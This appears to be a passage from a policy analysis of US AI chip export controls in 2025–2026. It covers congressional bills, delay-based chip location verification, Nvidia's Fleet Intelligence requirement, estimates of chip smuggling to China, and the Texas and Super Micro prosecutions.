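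The second meaning is harder to find in the text. The plan's stated purpose for location verification is to ensure chips are not in countries of concern, with no exception for chips that arrived with a license. Under the plan, the United States would also ask allies not to supply adversaries with what it is withholding, but it can hardly make that request convincingly about a product that American companies are selling to those adversaries.

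The opposing reading is that licensing defeats the plan's aim even if every exporter obeys the rules. This assumes that "adversaries" includes China as a country and not only its military, which is the natural interpretation of the word because the plan, unlike the January rule, doesn't separate civilian from military users. It also assumes that the plan's statement of purpose governs licensing decisions. This second assumption is weaker, because the plan uses the statement to introduce recommendations about enforcement. A White House policy document does not bind BIS as a statute would.

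On balance, the critics read the plan more accurately, because approving so many chips overrode its aim, although Beijing then prevented most of the effect. Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, were harsher about the policy as a whole. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), they argued that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit.

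### The GAIN AI Act

Congress's first serious attempt to limit the sales began before Trump approved the H200. In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. It would have given American customers a right of first refusal by requiring chipmakers to offer them advanced chips before getting permission to export the chips to China and certain other countries. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, the bill used thresholds such as memory bandwidth, so it covered the H20, which had fallen below the TPP limits.

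The act focused more on securing chips for American customers than on denying them to China. Its right of first refusal would not by itself have stopped a sale to China if no American customer wanted the chip. It would have mattered most for scarce chips like Blackwell and least for the H20, which few American companies would have bought.

Opponents of the GAIN AI Act thought it would hurt American chipmakers for little benefit. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* compared it to President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule and criticized it for covering older chips that companies had designed to comply with earlier limits. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* warned that it could weaken the American lead it was meant to protect. The criticism about older chips is fair, though if no American buyer exercises the right of first refusal,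 the act should mainly mean delays and paperwork for exporters.

Banks and his allies attached the act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so measures that might not pass alone have a better chance as part of it. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), Sacks urged Senate Republicans to leave the act out, and the administration worried that the act would undermine its strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with its recent deals on sales to China. In October 2025, the Senate nevertheless passed its NDAA with the act included, by 77 votes to 20, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported.

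The House version of the NDAA did not contain the act, so its fate depended on negotiations between the chambers. By mid-November the White House's legislative affairs office had joined Sacks's effort to stop it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association also opposed the act, while Microsoft supported it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025). Microsoft's support is unsurprising because it buys enormous quantities of AI chips. Negotiators left the act out of the final bill in December.

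The January rule's condition that exports to China must not delay American orders follows the same principle as the act, as Banks's office later pointed out. But the rule requires the exporter to certify that it is giving Americans priority, whereas the act would have given American customers the first chance to buy.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

In December 2025, Brian Mast introduced a different kind of bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which he chairs, approved it 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The vote came eight days after BIS released the text of the H200 rule.

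The committee's version divided chips into two groups. For chips in the H200's class, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a license for China or another country of concern. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. For stronger chips, such as top-end Blackwells, Commerce would have to refuse every application, with no waiver. It would also have to refuse applications for any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that reached the H200 group's limits on processing performance or performance density. That provision was meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just below the ban, as it had done with the H20.

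The bill would also have canceled existing licenses for the covered chips and barred Commerce from issuing new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for keeping ahead of China in AI. To help American companies in friendly countries, the bill would have exempted qualifying US cloud providers from some licensing requirements there. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cited this exemption when telling Republicans that the bill would support Trump's AI Action Plan.

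Congress would find it hard to block an individual sale, because Trump could veto the resolution and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Khawam points out that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales in 50 years and that none has stopped a sale. Advance notice would probably matter more. With it, members would have learned about a proposed sale to New Matrix, the buyer with the empty office, before BIS approved it instead of months later. In arms sales, committee leaders often settle their objections informally with the State Department before the formal notice arrives. Khawam doubts that this would work for chips, because the administration opposes the bill's purpose.

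He also questions the outright ban on stronger chips, because a ban in statute can outlast the reasons for it, while a review process can adjust. That is reasonable in general, but the administration had reversed itself on the H20 within three months, which gave Congress good reason to want a fixed rule.

The White House resisted the bill early on. Sacks answered "Correct" to a social media post that called it an assault on presidential authority. Shortly before the committee vote, around a dozen conservative influencers criticized the bill in very similar words, and two of them made the same typo. The publication Model Republic found that several had ties to a public relations firm with a history of undisclosed paid campaigns, but it did not identify who had paid, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. The constitutional objection behind the post Sacks endorsed is weak, because the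 Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. Congress has also intervened in export licensing before. In 1998, it removed commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's licensing authority because of concerns about China.

Banks wrote the Senate version to look much more like the administration's own policy. The bill "codifies President Trump's restrictions", according to Senator Jim Banks's office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which announced on July 14 that he had placed it in the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The version that negotiators had agreed by December combined parts of both, judging by Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting:

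| | House committee, January 2026 | Senate, July 2026 | Agreed version as reported, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Commerce must refuse licenses | Ban for 18 months | Ban for at least 18 months |
| H200-class chips | 30 days' notice; Congress can block a sale | Commerce certifies each license to Congress | 30 days in which Congress can block a license |
| Remote access | Not a central provision | Part of what Commerce certifies | Measures against Chinese use of chips abroad |

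The Senate's certification requirement would have significantly changed the rules for H200 sales. Senator Banks wanted the Commerce Department, as well as the exporter, to certify that a sale would not reduce American supply, break end-use rules or allow unauthorized remote access. Officials would then have had to answer to Congress for that claim themselves.

The defense bill then stalled until after the November elections. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats used Xi's visit to Washington in September to press for votes on chip legislation. White House spokesperson Kush Desai replied that the administration had "implemented the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". That claim is hard to defend for chips in the H200's class, which were easier to license for China in September 2026 than in December 2025.

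Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among congressional leaders. On December 3 he signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed that the defense bill would include the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips, and a bill on chipmaking equipment. At that day's hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and now said it supported the bill. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

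As of December 4, the final text had not been published and the act was not law. In the statements quoted, neither Desai nor Middleton said whether Trump would accept it. Trump could not veto the act without vetoing the whole defense bill, which makes a veto less likely than if the act were a separate bill.

If Trump signs the bill in December, the Blackwell ban would last until at least June 2028. BIS already presumes it will refuse such sales, so the ban would mainly stop Trump or BIS from changing that policy before then. By mid-2028, Blackwell will have been on the market longer than the H200 had been when Trump approved it, and Nvidia could make the same case for selling an older generation. The effect on H200s is less certain. The House committee's version would have canceled existing licenses, but neither Banks's summary of the Senate version nor Faisal's account of the final agreement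 mentions canceling them. If the licenses survive, Nvidia could resume shipments under them without giving Congress its 30 days.

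## Verifying where exported chips are

The Chip Security Act, another measure that congressional leaders agreed to put in the defense bill, deals with chips that have already left the United States. An export license names a buyer and a destination, but it doesn't let BIS know where the chip is a year later. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on verifying this after the sale but don't provide the means to do it. The AI Action Plan recommended exploring location features on the chips. The method that has attracted the most interest is to send a chip a message over a network and time its reply.

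### How a timed reply locates a chip

The technical name is delay-based location verification. It builds on a feature that advanced AI chips already have for proving their identity, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. In outline, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a unique secret key in each chip. The chip uses the key to sign messages, and nobody without the key can produce the same signature.
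2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. Since the signal has to go out and back, the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

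maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km. The real distance is usually much shorter, because indirect cable routes, network equipment, and the time the chip takes to sign the number all lengthen the round trip. A fast reply is thus strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away.

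A radius of 1,000 km is often precise enough for export controls, where the main question is which country the chip is in. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip in Hainan would need at least 20 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fiber. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out China, though the chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or western Indonesia. Ruling out China is harder from places near its border. Hanoi is about 140 km from the border, so a server in Hanoi could rule out China on its own only if the reply arrived within 1.4 milliseconds.

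Using several servers can narrow the area, because each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Suppose two servers are 900 km apart and the chip answers one in 4 milliseconds and the other in 6. The chip is then within 400 km of the first and 600 km of the second. Those circles overlap in a strip about 100 km wide and 425 km long. A third server off to one side would shorten the strip.

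Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the formula above, 32 km corresponds to a third of a millisecond, so even small network delays matter. At that accuracy the method can usually tell countries apart but not neighboring buildings, and it can't show who is using a chip. It would help little with the H200s that BIS has licensed for China, since an approved data center and a military institute across town would look the same. It is much better suited to chips that are barred from China entirely, such as Blackwells sold to a company in Malaysia.

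The cost of verifying chip locations is modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software that runs on the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to operate the servers. Spread over one million chips, even the highest server estimate is $12.50 per chip a year, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

The method works only when a chip is running and connected, so it can't locate chips in transit or in storage. A chip that never comes online might still be in its packaging, or it might have been diverted to China. If BIS had a list of the chips that should be online, it would at least know which ones to investigate.

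A capable adversary could also mislead the system by interfering with the network or the servers. The limit set by signal speed is robust but loose. Tighter estimates depend on assumptions about how internet traffic normally travels, and someone who controls the route can break those assumptions. Avellar and Grunewald suggest making such interference harder by placing more servers near high-risk countries and keeping a central register of chips. Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, because no hardware is tamper-proof. That standard is sensible for export enforcement because making smuggling slower, riskier and more expensive is worthwhile even if a state intelligence service could still get around the system.

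### Inspections, paperwork and other ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald compared ten verification methods that they think government or industry could put in place within about a year. Two concern the buyer's identity, two concern what the buyer does with the chips, and six concern location:

| Method | Effectiveness, as rated in the paper | Intrusion on the chip owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
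| Tracing shipping and customs documents | Low | Little | Documents can be false, and the trail fades after resale |
| On-site inspection | High | Considerable | Expensive in staff and travel |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Moderate, mostly during setup | Fake or staged footage |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Moderate | Fake or staged footage |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Moderate | Needs a register of chips and trained staff |
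| Timed replies | High | Little | No information before the chip is running |

The high ratings for timed replies and return requests are predictions, because enforcement agencies use neither method yet. Agencies have used on-site inspections for longer, and some have failed. In one 2026 smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment runs. An inspector could also have a running chip authenticate itself with its secret key, which is much harder to copy than a label.

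Tracing documents is the least promising of the six methods for finding smuggled chips. Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and distributors, which sell to smaller resellers around the world, and each sale takes the records further from any American company. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use document checks mainly to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling to forbidden customers.

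The most unusual idea is the return request. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner whose chips were already in China would struggle to get them back in time. If a company had secretly moved 200 of the 2,000 chips it claimed to have, a random request for 20 would include at least one missing chip about 88 percent of the time.

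The disruption to data centers would probably be tolerable. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center found that the center replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults, so data centers already have routines for removing chips. Embassies would have the harder job, because they would need secure storage and people who could recognize a fake chip.

A company could also sign a statement that its chips are where they should be. (This "company attestation" is different from the cryptographic attestation that a chip performs with its key.) Such statements cost almost nothing, and a smuggler will sign a false one. Their main use is legal, because prosecutors can bring charges over a false statement and inspectors have a specific claim to check.

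Physical trackers can help locate chips in transit, when timed replies don't work. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they considered at high risk of diversion. But a tracker follows the server or its packaging rather than the chip, and a careful smuggler will look for it.

Avellar and Grunewald conclude that no single method is enough. They would use timed replies for cheap, continuous screening, check some sites by video, and save on-site inspections for high-risk exports and cases where something looks wrong. They also want exporters and private auditors to do much of the checking, because BIS has too few staff and outdated technology. The United States does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

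Their proposal is persuasive mainly because the methods fail in different ways. A smuggler who can forge paperwork may not be able to produce a running chip on two days' notice. However, inspecting only declared sites would miss chips that a buyer never declared. According to the paper, the same approach contributed to the International Atomic Energy Agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program before 1991.

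### What Nvidia has built

Nvidia announced software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers monitor the condition of their chips across data centers and can also show which country the chips are in. Nvidia made it generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The software estimates location by combining data from the servers with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

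At first, customers could choose whether to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. By early November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program to get official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 30, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose business is renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep checking at customers' sites that products are still where they are permitted to be.

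The requirement is a real change, but its size is hard to judge. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date, did not list the chips covered and did not explain what would happen to a neocloud that refused. The software monitors more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one very large data center can hold. The requirement applies to neoclouds, not to every foreign buyer, so a front company posing as an ordinary business might avoid it.

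Nvidia supports the signed identity checks only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. That excludes the H200. The limit may well come from Nvidia's software rather than the older hardware, because developers have demonstrated a basic version of timed replies on the H100, which is from the same generation as the H200.

### "Yeah, of course we can do this"

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, is a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act. In May 2025 he told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

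The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been much more positive in private. "They never put anything in writing", he said, but when the talks turned to technical safeguards their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

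Foster's account alone would be weak evidence, because he wants the bill to pass and there is no written record. But it fits what Nvidia has done. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". That is close to saying that Nvidia could meet the bill's requirements, though slightly more cautious.

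The industry association had more reason to warn that the technology was "untested" than that it might be "infeasible". In March 2026, Fleet Intelligence was still two months from general release, and nobody had run timed replies across the world's data centers. The full system is still untested. But eight months after the association's warning, its best-known member announced that it would require foreign customers to use location software, so it is now very hard to maintain that the technology might not work at all.

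### Objections and replies

Opponents worry that location tracking could give attackers a new way into a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that chips already send out a lot of data about temperature and power use, so adding location would require little technical change. This is a fair answer for data centers that already share such data, but a weaker one for owners who deliberately keep their systems off outside networks. Inspection would be a better option for those owners. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an early draft of the bill required the Commerce Secretary to ensure that tracking introduced no exploitable vulnerabilities.

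A chip's timed reply to a location check reveals its identity and approximate location, but not what it is computing. Replies collected from every customer, however, would amount to a map of the world's AI data centers, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would want. Fleet Intelligence also collects data that customers use to monitor the health of their equipment. A narrow location check is therefore easier to justify on privacy grounds than sending all of this data to the US government. Nvidia's announcement did not specify whether BIS would receive any of it outside of audits.

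Verification could lead to lost sales, because foreign customers might choose chips that do not report to an American company. Chinese chipmakers can't currently supply many of them with enough alternative chips, but that could change. Some sellers also see an advantage in verification. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new requirements were "another hurdle" but that his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval for chips. BIS could encourage such promises by deciding applications faster when the buyer agrees to verification. Tracking is also more familiar to the industry than its lobbyists suggest, since Google uses similar systems to track its own chips, according to The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports*.

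Trade associations want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before the government requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it. The government could avoid this problem by running a trial in two or three countries where the risk of diversion is high, which would also have been a natural way to carry out the plan's recommendation.

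The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20 on July 31, 2025. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its chief security officer wrote a few days later that they should never have kill switches.

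The episode shows that an American company can lose sales merely because tracking is discussed, although Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases. The usual reply, that finding a chip is different from disabling it, is correct. According to CSIS, the early draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

Foster's proposals make this reply less convincing, however. In May 2025 he wanted regulators to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. He now plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate and to verify it before connecting, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A Chinese regulator could reasonably conclude that some supporters of location tracking see it as a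 first step towards remote control.

### What the administration did with the recommendation

The plan asked agencies only to "explore" location features with industry, so talks with chipmakers might be enough to satisfy it. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told Bloomberg in August 2025 that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips that would make them easier to track.

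BIS did not use delay-based verification in its January 2026 rule for H200-class chips. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still classed it as a method that the government did not use to enforce export controls. But BIS may have required it in individual licenses, whose terms are normally confidential.

The administration has therefore probably carried out at least part of the recommendation as worded, but it has made much less progress toward the recommendation's purpose, which was to ensure that chips are not in countries of concern. By the end of November 2026, Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds went further than anything BIS had put in its general rule for licensing H200s. But Nvidia can relax its own policy at any time, and it profits from the customers it is supposed to check, which are both good reasons for a legal requirement.

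### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the act in May 2025, two months before the plan. Eight representatives from both parties, including Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Foster, introduced it in the House on May 15. The original bill would have required companies to include location technology in their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Quite different groups have since supported the act. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a May 2026 commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey argued for it on much the same grounds as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

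The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, after changing it considerably. The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, who has no legal training, quotes the committee's text and compares its deadlines with the original:

| | May 2025 version | House committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | A mechanism for location verification | A "chip security mechanism", which can be software, hardware or physical, including on-site audits |
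| Deadline for requiring it | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Deadline for the reporting requirement | 180 days | 1 year |
| Deadline for assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms found appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

The first change matters most because Commerce could satisfy the committee's version by requiring periodic audits, without any tracking by the chip itself. Newsroom America lists company attestations as another option. Rehman thinks industry pressure explains the longer deadlines, which is plausible but unproven.

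The flexibility has some merit because timed replies suit a large data center with a good connection, while an audit may suit an isolated one. But some methods are weaker than others, and the Commerce Department could choose the weakest to avoid a dispute with Nvidia. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which could give dishonest owners time to prepare. The wording allows unannounced audits, but Congress could easily have required them.

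The act also limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. In March 2026, a chipmaker could have cited this limit to argue against any tracking by the chip. Nvidia's November announcement makes that argument harder, at least for Blackwell and later chips, because it is difficult to call a technique infeasible once Nvidia has required its customers to use it.

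The committee's reporting requirement would make companies tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after allowing reasonable time to check or repair it. They would also have to report signs of tampering. Companies could therefore have to report a chip that stopped responding, even without evidence of smuggling. This would partly fix the main weakness of timed replies, though BIS might receive many reports about broken equipment.

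The committee's version also allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. This is unfortunate because several of the other methods depend on such a record. An inspector who finds 1,500 chips in a building needs to know whether there should be 2,000, and BIS can't ask to see randomly chosen chips without a list of serial numbers.

According to Faisal, the version agreed for the defense bill directs Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips shipped abroad. The word "or" suggests negotiators kept the committee's choice of methods. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports the act, said any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The act would not guarantee that if inventory monitoring is enough to comply.

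The committee's deadlines could still change in the final text. If they don't and Trump signs the bill in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2027 to require the basic mechanisms, almost two and a half years after the plan. The 180-day deadline in the original version would have fallen in June 2027. Commerce could take until December 2030 to make stronger mechanisms mandatory, or decide never to require them. The committee's text applies to chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so chips already installed abroad would probably be exempt unless their owners moved them to someone else.

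## Smuggling cases, inspections and the capacity to enforce

BIS can learn from tracking that a chip may have gone missing, but someone still has to visit the building, question the owner and bring a case. The AI Action Plan's second recommendation covered this work, calling for a joint effort with the intelligence agencies and possibly more inspections. How much this work matters depends on how many chips smugglers get into China, which nobody knows precisely.

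### How large the smuggling is

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave an influential early estimate of smuggling to China. It estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled there in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a tenth of the AI training compute China acquired that year. The figures were extrapolated from cases reported by journalists. The paper also identified 132 offers of controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

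Smuggling seems to have grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100 on 8-bit numbers. An H200 also counts as one, and a Blackwell B200 as more than two. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

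Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, since every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China. On the export side, it added up the quantities alleged in indictments and press investigations, reduced the total to account for false or exaggerated claims, and then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips a vendor typically sells. Reporters can find these vendors fairly easily because selling the chips is legal in China.

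The export-side estimate depends mostly on the assumed detection rate. Public allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If 150,000 of those reached China and they were a quarter of everything smuggled, which is close to Epoch AI's central assumption, the total would be 600,000. It would be 1.5 million if they were 10 percent, and under 190,000 if they were 80 percent. The 25 percent figure is an educated guess that draws on research into how often governments catch tax evasion and corporate fraud.

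Epoch AI's median estimate was about 530,000 from the export side and about 700,000 from the Chinese side. It combined the two estimates by averaging the simulated results, which automatically narrows the range. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than either method's own lower bound (180,000 and 230,000), so the published range is probably too narrow.

Converted to H100-equivalents, the three main estimates compare as follows, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses:

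| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | Based on CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| Both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

These three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. Epoch AI arrives at a higher figure for 2025 mainly because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells.

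Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but we would expect a gap in this direction if exporters lie to Malaysian customs and importers have no reason to lie to Chinese customs. At around $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference is worth about 100,000 chips, a little over a fifth of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved by all routes.

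In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reported an estimate by analysts of up to 1.5 million smuggled Nvidia chips, drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts. The top of Epoch AI's range was lower, at about 1.1 million chips by the end of 2025, but another year of smuggling could account for some of the difference.

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had delivered more than five times as much computing power to China by the end of 2025 as Nvidia's licensed H200 sales had by late October 2026, even using the upper estimate of those sales. Licensing also does not remove the demand for smuggled chips, because the Blackwells that Chinese buyers want most are still barred from sale to China.

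### The Texas case

On December 8, 2025, the day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, the Justice Department unsealed a case against people who had been smuggling them there. The department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* calls the investigation Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

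The sum includes attempted exports, so it overstates what China received. Epoch AI, citing the plea agreement, counts 1,776 chips that reached China. At about $30,000 each, they would have cost around $53 million, or a third of the total. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

Prosecutors charged two more men who have not admitted anything:

- Benlin Yuan ran the US subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company. He is charged with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors allege that he arranged inspections of mislabeled chips and discussed what false story might get detained equipment released.
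- Fanyue Gong owned a technology company in New York. He is charged with conspiring to smuggle goods, which carries up to 10 years. Prosecutors allege that workers under his direction relabeled chips that front buyers had obtained.

The Justice Department did not disclose what first alerted investigators, but the allegation about detained equipment shows that the authorities had stopped at least one shipment before they arrested Yuan. Hsu faced a maximum of 10 years in prison, and the court set sentencing for February 18, 2026. Yuan and Gong were in custody when the department unsealed the case.

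Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called the smuggled chips "the building blocks of AI superiority". That description fits poorly with the White House's decision the same day to allow sales of the same model to China. By May, BIS had approved exports to China worth very roughly 150 times as much as Hsu's scheme, at Nvidia's reported price for the H200. A defense lawyer could reasonably argue at sentencing that the government no longer treats these chips as too dangerous for China, and prosecutors would have to answer that the crime is evading the government's control over who buys them.

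### The Super Micro case

The largest chip-smuggling case so far became public in March 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The department did not name the US server maker that Liaw co-founded, but it is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. Chang worked in the company's Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

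According to the indictment, the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claim to be the end user, while intermediaries sent many of the servers on to China. Prosecutors gave a value for the diverted servers only for about three weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China, about a fifth of the two-year purchases. The H20 restriction had just cut off China's main legal supply of Nvidia chips.

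Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China. If so, the scheme alone would account for between a tenth and a fifth of all smuggled computing power, based on Epoch AI's median estimate.

Each defendant faced one count of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and two other conspiracy counts that carry up to five years each. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment.

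*Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might help the defense. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. Sun's plea does not prove Liaw's guilt, but Sun could become an important witness if he agrees to testify.

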